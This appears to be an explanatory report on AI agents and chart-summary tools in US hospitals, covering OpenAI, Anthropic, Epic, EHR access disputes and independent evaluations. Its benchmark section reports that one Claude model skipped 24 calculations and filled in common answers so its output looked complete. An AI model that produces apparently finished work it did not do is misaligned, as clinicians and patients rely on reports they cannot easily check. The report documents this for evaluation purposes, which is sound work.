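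Abridge and Ambience were already building scribes on OpenAI's models by January, an older relationship that is easy to confuse with this one. Hospitals have used those scribes with real patients for some time, but buyers can learn very little from that record about whether an agent can navigate a payer's website.

| Use of OpenAI's technology | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with medical search and shared templates | On sale since January |
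| Scribes and other products built on OpenAI's models | In use |
| Connection to Epic | Available since September, with UCSF Health as a pilot partner |
| Computer-use agents | Available since 16 November, with partners still testing |

In OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), UCSF's chief executive said its frontline teams were still helping to validate the Epic connection in practice. OpenAI's strongest evidence from live care concerns a different tool. In January, it cited a study with Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, in which an assistant built on OpenAI's models reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. That assistant advised clinicians but did not operate their software.

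Computer use has the shortest track record of these four uses, and its mistakes can do the most damage. A hospital could start with a routine, reversible task, such as checking the status of requests in payers' portals, and log every correction before letting the agent fill in a form.

### Claude for Healthcare

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, within days of OpenAI's product. It connected Claude to four reference sources:

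- Medicare's coverage database, with national and regional rules on what Medicare pays for
- ICD-10, the standard codes for diagnoses and hospital procedures
- the National Provider Identifier registry, which identifies clinicians and organisations
- PubMed, the main index of medical research

These work well together in a Medicare case. Suppose a 70-year-old man in Ohio has traditional Medicare, and his doctor wants to treat his back pain with an epidural steroid injection, which needs approval there under the WISeR trial. Claude looks up the coverage rule for his region, which in this invented case covers the injection for pain from an irritated nerve root but not for general low back pain. The request uses diagnosis code M54.50, for unspecified low back pain. However, the doctor's notes describe pain down one leg and weakness in the foot, so the better code may be M54.16, for a nerve root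 problem in the lower back.

Claude can point out the mismatch, but the doctor has to decide which diagnosis is right. Choosing a code only because Medicare pays for it would be fraud. Claude then confirms the doctor's identity and specialty in the registry, and can search PubMed for studies if the request needs them.

The same sources would help much less with the 52-year-old woman's MRI, because her employer's insurer writes its own policy, which is not in Medicare's database. The four sources also don't contain patient records, so a hospital must link its own. All four are public, and OpenAI's data plugin uses some of them too, so neither company can rely on them to keep customers.

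Anthropic also supplied a skill for reviewing prior authorization requests, as a template for customers to adapt to their own policies. It guides Claude through comparing coverage requirements with clinical guidelines, the patient's records and any appeal documents. The rules on who may deny a request apply whichever company's model prepares the file.

### The origin of MCP and skills

Some of the technology in Google's product started at Anthropic. Anthropic published MCP in 2024, introduced skills for Claude in October 2025, and released the skills format as an open standard that December. In the same month, it gave MCP to a new foundation that OpenAI co-founded under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

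In Anthropic's format, a skill is a folder whose main file contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents or small programs. The model first loads only the description. If a task matches it, the model loads the instructions, and it opens the other files only when the task requires them. A hospital can therefore keep hundreds of skills available without filling the model's context window.

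Shared formats make it easier to change suppliers. Any capable model should be able to read a written procedure for preparing a spine clinic's charts. Moving a skill still takes some testing, because its instructions may name tools that exist in only one product.

### Anthropic's later work in health care

Anthropic's largest health care deal of the year may be the one with Optum. *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims* (Pennic, 2026) reported in July that Optum would use Claude in claims and revenue work. Optum is also one of Google's seven launch customers, so it could use Claude through two suppliers. It could then compare the suppliers by giving both the same claims.

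That month, Anthropic also launched Claude Science, started its own drug discovery programme and funded research on rare diseases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026). These announcements had less to do with hospitals' daily work.

Anthropic offers computer use too, and made a new version of its tool generally available to developers on 20 August. *Claude computer use in healthcare* (Locatelli, 2026) reports that Asteroid, a company that had early access, runs thousands of computer-use agents a week in health care, eight times as many as six months before. Locatelli works for Asteroid, which sells such agents. The count of runs doesn't show how many ended correctly, but it suggests that some health care organisations have moved beyond trials. Locatelli credits both better models and better engineering around them, so a hospital that buys only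 the model should not expect the same results.

Anthropic's health lead, Syed Mohiuddin, said at HLTH that AI can already help with administrative work, but that acting for patients will require more complete records and stronger validation. Deans (2026) reported his remarks in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, a day after OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's agents also leave messages unsent and notes unsigned, so the two companies set fairly similar limits on what software can do alone. Paperwork is hard to separate from care, since a wrong answer in the request for the woman's MRI could delay the scan by weeks.

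### The consumer health assistants

Both companies also offer health assistants to the public, separate from their hospital products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, more than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT about health care, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans can connect their own medical records. Since November, these have included records from the EHR vendor athenahealth, according to *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude* (Pennic, 2026).

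Results for consumer health assistants don't apply to hospital products, or vice versa. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health, the consumer assistant, 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52% of true emergencies, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). That is alarming for someone deciding at home whether to go to hospital, but it is not an error rate for ChatGPT for Healthcare, where a clinician asks the questions and can examine the patient. The hospital product's 99% is also poor evidence that the consumer assistant is safe.

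## Epic and Oracle Health, the companies that hold the records

Every agent that reads hospital charts depends on the company that supplies the EHR. Google's and Amazon's agents use interfaces that the vendor provides, and OpenAI's computer-use agents work through the vendor's screens. The vendors also sell their own AI, and they can build it into the software that clinicians already use for much of the day. If the chart already shows a summary at the top, a doctor has little reason to open another program to get one.

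Epic held 43.7% of the US acute care hospital EHR market in 2025, Oracle Health 21.9% and MEDITECH 14.7%, according to figures in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* from KLAS Research, which surveys hospitals about their software. Only two health systems with more than 10 hospitals chose an EHR for their whole organisation that year, and both chose Epic. Among the vendors that won new business, only Epic and the much smaller TruBridge gained share, according to KLAS's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*.

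Epic reaches a far larger share of people than of hospitals. Its customers treat more than 280 million people in the United States, roughly four-fifths of the population, according to a company figure cited in *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026). A patient presumably counts after one visit to a clinic that uses Epic.

### Epic's assistants for clinicians, patients and billing staff

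Epic groups its AI under three names, one for each kind of user. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* describes their tasks:

| Assistant | Users | Main tasks | One reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Clinicians | Chart summaries, visit notes, discharge summaries | 68% of surveyed users said summaries that included outside notes gave them new information |
| Emmie | Patients | Scheduling, explaining test results, general questions | 58% fewer billing messages at Rush University Medical Center |
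| Penny | Billing staff | Coding and prior authorization | 42% less time to submit authorization requests at Summit Health |

*Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports the result for Art, and HIT Consultant reported the other two. All three figures come from Epic or its customers. Summit's 42% reduction could be in staff work or in the delay before the request goes out. If it is in staff work, a typical 20-minute request would take just under 12 minutes.

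Some of the savings are small. Ochsner Health reported that Emmie had saved its call centre more than 1,000 hours in 10 months, about 23 hours a week, or a little over half a full-time job. Fierce Healthcare links that figure to Ask Emmie, a chat assistant in Epic's patient portal. But the first hospital group to use Ask Emmie started in March, five months before the article, so the 10 months must include some earlier feature.

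Epic released its own ambient scribe on 4 February 2026 as AI Charting and now appears to call it Chart with Art. The scribe also suggests orders, so if the doctor tells the woman with back pain that she needs a blood test, the order can be ready to sign when the visit ends. By August, clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using the scribe, and nurses at 11 health systems had a bedside version.

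More than 85% of Epic's customers used its AI by March. That shows how easily Epic can distribute new features, but a hospital presumably counts as a user even if only one department uses one of the 120 features. In August, more than 300 health systems were using Epic's chart summaries, which compete most directly with Google's.

Epic is also moving into the first step of prior authorization, and four health systems can now check a payer's requirements in the EHR while the doctor places the order. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health take part, and Epic is testing the link with 16 more payers. The woman's doctor could learn about the six-week physiotherapy rule before the patient left the room, whereas Google's agent would find it only after someone asked it to prepare the request.

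Epic also plans to add a model called Curiosity to its EHR in March 2027. It trained Curiosity on Cosmos, its research database, which covers over 320 million patients and which outside companies would struggle to match. Yale researchers tested the model on 3,000 patients who had gone home after an emergency department visit for abdominal pain. It was better than a conventional model at predicting which of them would return and need admission.

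### Agent Factory

Early adopters are already using Agent Factory, Epic's platform for building and monitoring AI agents, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. A hospital can adapt one of Epic's existing features or create a new agent in a visual builder, without writing code. It then gives the agent local policies and reference documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). The agent is similar to a custom skill in Google's product, except that it runs inside the EHR.

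Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, told MedCity News that hospitals can deploy these agents with Epic's "existing guardrails and controls". That should save their security staff from having to review another supplier.

Advocate Health already has autonomous agents that prepare charts for its infusion clinics and inpatient pharmacy, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026). The same post reports that ECU Health saves about 20 hours a week with chart summaries that case managers use to plan discharges at nine hospitals. Fierce Healthcare attributes the 20 hours to a different ECU agent, which summarises patient transfer requests. If the saving covers all nine hospitals, it averages little more than two hours a week at each.

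### Oracle Health's rebuilt record system

Oracle launched a new EHR with built-in AI and voice controls in August 2025, and KLAS called 2026 a critical year for Oracle's customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Many were postponing decisions until the company's direction became clearer. Pew reported for KLAS that Oracle Health's market share and customer satisfaction had both fallen for three years in a row.

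Oracle's Clinical AI Agent drafts notes for clinicians to edit and sign. In March 2026 Oracle extended it to US emergency departments and hospital wards. Oracle does not appear to have disclosed how many hospitals run its new EHR, so it is hard to tell whether the rebuilt system has changed customers' minds. At least one large customer, Baptist Health South Florida, will switch to Epic in summer 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*.

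### How outside software gets access

An outside developer normally registers its software with the EHR vendor and receives credentials for the vendor's FHIR interfaces. The hospital then decides whether to enable the connection and which data it covers. Finally, each user signs in, or the software uses a background account, as Amazon's phone agents do. The vendor decides what the interface can do and the terms for using it.

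Outside software can read patient records much more easily than it can write to them. Standard FHIR interfaces let approved software retrieve medicines, allergies, test results and notes. Writing depends on which functions the vendor offers and the hospital enables, so Amazon's agent can book a visit in Epic but cannot change an allergy entry. ONC, the federal health IT office, wants its certification programme to favour interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions", according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Until outside software can write more to the record, Epic's own tools have an advantage. Epic's scribe can draft a blood test order for the doctor, while Google's read-only agent can only mention the test in a summary.

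Fees can limit access even when the vendor approves it. Clark Hill's *The Interoperability Wars* (2026), a law firm's presentation, includes cases in which the price makes wider use impractical. Agents are especially exposed because they request more data than people do. Suppose a vendor charges half a cent per request and an agent makes 60 requests to prepare a chart. At 3,000 charts a day, the fees would be $900 a day, or about $330,000 a year. (The price and the volumes are invented.)

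A developer that can't get a suitable interface can have its software read the vendor's screens, which Clark Hill considers fragile, or query the hospital's database directly, which carries the highest legal and security risk.

The federal ban on information blocking is supposed to keep vendors from abusing this position. A developer of certified EHR software can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the American College of Cardiology. It can also lose its certification, and its customers could then lose federal incentive payments, Healthcare Dive reported. Because revoking certification would also hurt hospitals, regulators may hesitate to do it to a company as large as Epic.

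The government has barely enforced the ban. People had submitted nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026, but there had been no enforcement since 2021, according to Birmingham Medical News' *The Wait Is Over*. That month, ONC began sending letters of nonconformity to certain EHR developers over the performance of their interfaces and possible information blocking. The letters are a formal step but not fines, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

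ONC also proposed in December 2025 to state explicitly that the right to access records includes access by autonomous AI systems. Another proposal would narrow an exception that lets a vendor provide data on agreed terms, so that take-it-or-leave-it contracts and fees out of line with the market no longer qualify, according to King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector*.

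The final rule of October 2026 contains neither change. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven, but postponed decisions on information blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which represents EHR vendors, had objected to the information-blocking proposals and welcomed the delay. ONC had presented the wording on AI as a clarification, so existing rules may already cover agents, but a developer that a vendor turns away has no explicit text to cite.

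### The disputes over Epic's records

A company that believes a vendor is blocking it can complain to the government but cannot sue under the information-blocking rule. Clark Hill explains that companies turn to antitrust, contract and tort law instead, and Epic is now involved in several such disputes:

| Dispute | Issue | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Particle Health v. Epic | Whether Epic blocked a rival that supplies records to payers | Four of nine claims continue |
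| Texas v. Epic | Whether Epic uses its control of records to shut out competitors | Pending |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | How Epic grants or withholds access to data | Reported in August 2026, no public charges |
| Epic v. Health Gorilla and several of its clients | Whether companies obtained patient records improperly | One client has admitted improper sharing, and Epic has dropped its claims against another |

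Particle sued Epic in September 2024, alleging that Epic cut off dozens of Particle's customers from records, delayed approval of new ones and publicly portrayed Particle as a security risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. A year later, the judge dismissed five claims, including defamation, but let three federal antitrust claims and one contract-interference claim continue, Healthcare Dive reported. The judge has not decided whether those allegations are true.

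Texas made a broader argument when it sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that the company uses restrictions and fees to keep hospitals from choosing competitors. The state is seeking penalties, court orders and structural changes that would restore competition, according to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*. In a January filing, Epic denied the claims and said it would ask the court to dismiss them (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit*). No ruling appears to have followed, and The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

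Epic says its customers control access to their records, and that it acted against Particle out of concern for privacy and security. It accuses Particle of obtaining confidential records under false pretences, which Particle denies.

The Health Gorilla case shows why that concern is reasonable. Exchange networks share records quickly because members trust each other to say honestly why they need the records, and a dishonest request for "treatment" looks much like an honest one. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* reports that GuardDog Telehealth, one of the companies in the case, admitted to improper record sharing. Epic also accused SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped those claims in June and that SelfRx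 said it did not know who had taken the records.

Epic could be right about misuse and still be restricting competition. A court could look at whether Epic applies the same checks to competitors as to other companies, and whether it restores access once a company fixes a problem. Google and OpenAI both have connections to Epic, so Epic is not shutting out the largest AI companies. The lawsuits will matter more to them if Epic raises its fees or keeps the most useful write functions for its own agents.

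### Choosing between the vendor's agents and a layer across systems

A hospital that keeps nearly everything in one Epic system should usually start with Epic's agents. They appear on the screen clinicians already use and can draft notes and orders in the chart. Sha Edathumparampil, Baptist Health South Florida's chief digital and information officer, likes Epic's approach because clinicians won't have to open several applications.

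Epic's agents also have access to some records of care given elsewhere. Art's summaries include notes that arrive through Care Everywhere, Epic's network for exchanging records, and since August hospitals have been able to share full-quality scans through it. At a hospital that uses Epic, Google's agent would mostly read the same chart and be able to do less with it. It would be more useful for tasks that depend on office documents or the hospital's contracts with payers.

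A merged hospital system with several EHRs has a better reason to buy a layer such as Google's. Suppose a group has seven hospitals on Epic and five on Oracle Health, and the woman whose blood clot was treated at an Oracle hospital then visits a spine clinic on Epic. Epic's agent could find her apixaban only if the exchange had delivered the Oracle record, while an agent connected to both systems could search each chart directly. The group could also write and test one skill for all 12 hospitals. With the vendors' own agents, it would have to test two sets and train staff who move between hospitals on both.

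That advantage may not last, because merged systems often move everyone to one EHR, as Northwell is doing. If the five Oracle hospitals will switch in three years and the layer takes nine months to connect and test, the group gets 27 months of use from it. If they will switch in 15 months, the group gets only six, and waiting for Epic's agents is probably wiser. Cook County Health in Chicago is about to start such a move, bringing two hospitals, its community clinics and its jail health service onto Epic from February 2027, according to *Cook County Health to Deploy Epic Enterprise EHR Across Hospitals, Community Clinics* (Pennic, 2026).

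A hospital that expects to switch from Epic to another EHR should also consider that it would probably have to rebuild any agents it made in Agent Factory. It could keep using skills written for a separate layer once it had connected the new EHR and retested them.

Other companies also supply such a layer. *Suki debuts agentic operating system* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the scribe company Suki launched one in November to connect a hospital's software and AI agents, and that it also launched an agent for prior authorization. Any of these products will still need the EHR vendors' interfaces, so before signing a contract for one, a merged system should find out what each vendor charges for heavy use and which functions it allows.

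## Independent tests of AI that reads patient records

No independent study appears to have tested Gemini for healthcare, which is less than a month old. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reported on a study in Nature that found safety gaps in 17% of summaries from a different Google product, an agent that handles personal health tasks.

The most useful evidence comes from tests of similar software, some of it running on an older Google model. Much of this evidence comes from Stanford, whose medical school is one of Google's launch customers.

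### How often summaries are wrong

Researchers distinguish a hallucination, which has no basis in the chart, from an inaccuracy, which contradicts the chart. An omission leaves out something a clinician needs to know.

Stanford has published results for two systems that its doctors used with real patients. ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record from inside the EHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 719 summaries from ChatEHR's first three months of general use. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. MedAgentBrief drafted hospital discharge summaries for 11 physicians during a 10-week pilot in 2025. The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

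Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried an early version of Epic's chart summary tool on recent patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) sorts the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) covers only omissions, in AI summaries of 25 hospital stays. In the largest manual count, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

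| Test | Model | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR | Varies with the length of the record | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary | Not measured |
| MedAgentBrief | Gemini 2.5 Pro | In 2% of summaries | In 20% | In 25% |
| Epic's early tool | GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5 comments, including other errors | Counted with hallucinations | 46 comments |
| OmitEHR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not measured | Not measured | At least 5.6 per summary |
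| Asgari and colleagues | 18 test set-ups | 1.47% of sentences | No separate figure | 3.45% |

The units differ too much to rank the systems. A per-sentence rate also makes errors look rarer than they are for someone reading whole summaries. At Asgari's rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain a hallucination if errors were spread evenly. Clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, so about one summary in eight would contain a hallucination that serious.

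Hallucination rates also depend on how a test defines hallucination. If a chart lists metformin but never mentions diabetes, and the summary says the patient has diabetes, a strict reviewer would call that a hallucination. A doctor might call it a reasonable inference, though some patients take metformin for other conditions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 15% to 35% in earlier tests of AI clinical notes, and argues that such tests typically used the strict definition.

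Stanford used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the errors in ChatEHR's summaries. It compared each passage of a summary with up to 200 similar passages from the patient's chart. This method can flag a true statement if the search misses the passage that supports it, and it cannot detect omissions. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.6.

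Human reviewers of errors from ChatEHR's pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, wrong numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and misread care plans, such as a lung investigation described as a heart one. Getting the order wrong could be dangerous. If a summary reversed the switch from naproxen to apixaban for the woman with back pain, anyone who relied on it would think she was now taking naproxen.

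### Which errors could hurt a patient

Most errors in these studies were minor. MedAgentBrief's physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited drafts as harmless and one as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford University's article lists 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, but the other figures leave only 11.) The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A later doctor could have misunderstood what the tablets were for. Independent reviewers disagreed with the rating and thought the draft posed no risk.

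*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, an older test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, also found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but an average can hide a rare, serious mistake. In San Diego, a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was severe according to the cardiologist's note but moderate in the summary. Patients with severe stenosis may need a new valve, so the error could delay an operation.

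Omissions look like the larger problem, and doctors may not notice most of them. Physicians reviewing MedAgentBrief's drafts reported omissions in a quarter of them. Lin and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave two clinicians a list of ten possible omissions for each summary. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

The gap has several possible causes. According to epocrates, MedAgentBrief drafted, refined and then checked each summary, which may have produced better text. Its physicians also knew the patients and may have reported only what mattered to them. Lin and colleagues showed their reviewers a short AI-written background note with each possible omission, which could have made some omissions seem more important. Still, people find it much easier to judge a missing fact once somebody has pointed it out.

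The two clinicians who reviewed the summaries often disagreed about what they should contain. At least one confirmed 141 of the 250 possible omissions, but both confirmed only 71. A summary would have to include nearly everything to satisfy both clinicians, and it would then no longer be short.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text other physicians had written. A hospital that adopted the AI summaries might get more complete accounts, but the AI versions also contained more invented statements.

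### Tests of agents that work in a record system

An AI agent has to find the right records itself, whereas a summary tool is given the notes. In some tests, the agent also has to place orders. *MedAgentBench* (2025) measures these abilities with 300 tasks that clinicians wrote for a simulated electronic health record system, which uses the FHIR data standard and holds more than 700,000 records on 100 patients.

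In an invented example, a task asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and order a supplement if it is below 3.5. The agent requests the result, gets 3.2, works out the dose from the instructions, and sends a second request to create the order. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that the agent has one attempt and at most eight rounds of requests. An order for the right drug at the wrong dose earns no credit.

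The first 12 models tested, including Gemini 2.0 Pro, completed between 4% and just under 70% of the tasks. In a follow-up, GPT-4.1 completed 91%, or 98% with a memory component, which would leave six failures in 300. The tasks are short and clearly specified, and the test is now too easy to show much difference between good models.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on harder questions about what a chart contains. Its 2,931 questions came from clinicians, and the agent has to answer them from real hospital records in FHIR format. Some depend on the order of events or require a search through thousands of entries. Others have no matching record, and the agent has to recognise that. If the chart contains no tuberculosis test, for example, inventing a date for the last one would be worse than giving no answer.

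Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *HealthAgentBench*. They work at Microsoft, which sells a competing health product, but they tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not test Gemini. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the 75 tasks, compared with 32% for its predecessor, Opus 5, and 50.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

That overall score says little about chart reading, because many of the tasks involve CT scans, MRI scans or tissue slides. Liu and colleagues also dropped any category in which every model passed every task, which lowers the total. Two of the remaining categories are closer to the work Google's agent does:

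- **Answering specific questions from records.** Opus 5.5 got all 51 questions right. With so few questions, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%.
- **Finding errors that nobody has pointed out.** Liu and colleagues planted mistakes such as impossible vital signs and conflicting entries among more than 800,000 rows of data. Opus 5.5 passed four of the eight tasks, the best result of any model.

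A request for the dose of apixaban is a specific question. A nurse who asks the agent to prepare a chart also expects it to notice if two medicine lists disagree. That is closer to the second category, although the agent has far less to search in one patient's chart.

Opus 5 answered 48 of the 51 questions correctly when they came in five batches, but only 27 when they came all at once. In that run, it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from the examples it had received. This failure would be hard to spot in a hospital because every question had an answer and the file looked complete.

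An agent that can write to the record may also fail to do what it planned. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little hormone because of faulty signals from her pituitary gland. The agent wrongly concluded that the adrenal glands themselves were at fault. Its written plan included an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but the agent never created the order, so a doctor who read only the plan would think the referral had gone out.

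*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on insurance work, with 135 tasks in a simulated EHR, two payer portals and a fax system. The tasks cover prior authorization, appeals and orders for medical equipment. The paper reports a "substantial gap" between what agents could do in April and what the work requires. These agents clicked through screens, so the result applies more directly to OpenAI's computer-use agents than to Google's connectors. The benchmark also has no separate library of medical policies, as *CHI-Bench* (2026) points out. It therefore puts less weight on comparing a chart with a payer's rule, the step that went wrong for the man with arthritis.

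### How far the results apply to Google's agent

Some of the older problems have gone. The tool in San Diego could handle only 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, including its answer. Physicians mentioned that limit 27 times, and one said it had restricted the summary to two notes. Current models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

A larger limit does not prevent every omission. The San Diego physicians also reported that the tool left out facts from notes it had read, such as preparations for a kidney transplant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, still left out facts that clinicians wanted. The models that customers can choose in Gemini for healthcare are even newer and may well omit less, but nobody outside Google seems to have measured this.

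Google's agent can also fail in more ways than the Stanford tools. MedAgentBrief worked from one hospital's notes about a current stay, whereas Gemini for healthcare may first have to find a patient's charts in several systems and match them. None of the summary studies tested that step, so Google's agent could make errors more often than those studies found, even if its models are better.

A hospital may also stop using a tool before the test results are published. Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026, before the paper came out, to make way for a similar tool from its EHR vendor. Stanford's researchers now plan a system for evaluating vendors' tools, which they could also use to test Gemini for healthcare.

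### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Google and its competitors all rely on a person to check the agent's work. Findings about human review should carry over to newer models better than accuracy scores do, because clinicians change more slowly than models. Researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a leading review attributed it mainly to how people divide their attention.

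*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's advice did not remove the effect.

Good AI advice does not always help doctors. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, also in *AI Consilium*, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects named in its title.

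In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and answered again. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. The risk from bad advice is higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

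The pathologists formed their own view before they saw the AI's. A nurse who reads an AI summary before the chart hasn't yet formed a view, so she might accept a mistake more readily. A study of chart summaries would have to test that directly, for example by planting errors in summaries of old charts and counting how many the nurses found.

There is even less evidence on whether clinicians open the sources behind a summary. MedAgentBrief linked each statement to its source note, but Stanford does not appear to have published how often physicians followed the links. ChatEHR had no automatic citations when Shah and colleagues described it. They warned that users may check AI text less as they get used to it, and recommended tracking how often users open the source documents.

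There is indirect evidence that physicians using MedAgentBrief did spend time on its drafts. They thought it saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but EHR logs showed that it saved three minutes at most. The researchers' explanation was that checking and revising a draft felt easier than writing one.

Hospitals cannot rely on users to report problems. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback on its answers. Physicians in San Diego sometimes rated a summary positively but described a problem with it in their comments, so counting thumbs-up ratings would have missed some of the problems.

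OmitEHR, the tool that Lin and colleagues built, could help catch omissions. It learns from old summaries which facts doctors usually include, then flags any that a new summary lacks. It takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. But neither clinician confirmed 109 of its 250 flags, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about four of every ten. OmitEHR also can't flag a fact in a chart that the agent never opened, unless it can access that chart itself.

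### How many errors would get through

A simple calculation shows what a hospital needs to know. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 summaries a day, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 70% of those errors. The agent makes 20 serious errors a day and reviewers miss six. All these rates are assumptions, and changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Serious errors a day | Missed by reviewers |
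|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 |
| 3,000 summaries a day | 60 | 18 |
| 1% contain a serious error | 10 | 3 |
| 5% contain a serious error | 50 | 15 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | 20 | 2 |
| Reviewers catch 40% | 20 | 12 |

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. If a better model cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, a reviewer would see a serious error only once in 200 summaries and might stop looking carefully. If the share of errors caught then fell from 70% to 30%, reviewers would miss 3.5 errors a day instead of 6. The number of errors reaching patients' care would fall by only about 40%, even though the model made 75% fewer.

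The type of error matters too. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors are omissions and eight are wrong or invented facts. If reviewers catch 90% of the wrong facts by following citations but only 40% of the omissions, they miss eight errors a day, about seven of them omissions. Catching every wrong fact would reduce the misses by less than one a day, while catching 70% of the omissions would reduce them by almost four.

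A reviewer has to read the chart to find every omission in a summary. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 100 million patient visits in which doctors took more than five minutes to review a chart. If reading a summary takes one minute and checking it takes two, the agent saves two minutes per chart, or about 33 hours a day at a hospital that reviews 1,000 charts daily. If checking takes as long as reading the chart, each chart takes six minutes instead of five, and the hospital loses about 17 hours a day. The summary could still be useful as a second look that catches things the clinician missed.

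Whether six missed errors a day is an improvement also depends on how often clinicians overlook something serious when they read charts without AI. If they do so in 1% of charts, they miss ten a day, and the agent with its reviewers would be safer. At a rate of only 0.3%, they miss three a day, and the agent would double that number.

A hospital could measure its own error rates without checking every summary. Reading 50 randomly chosen charts in full each day would take about four hours. After 20 days the hospital would have checked 1,000 summaries, and if it found 20 serious errors, the true rate would probably lie between 1.2% and 3.1%. It could do the same with a sample of charts that staff had prepared without the agent, ideally using reviewers who did not know which charts the agent had helped prepare.

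## Privacy, security and responsibility for errors

A US hospital can let an AI agent read a patient's chart without her consent. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, lets providers and payers use records for treatment, payment and running their organisations, and lets them hire other companies to help. Both the hospital and the company it hires have legal duties.

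### The contract for patient data

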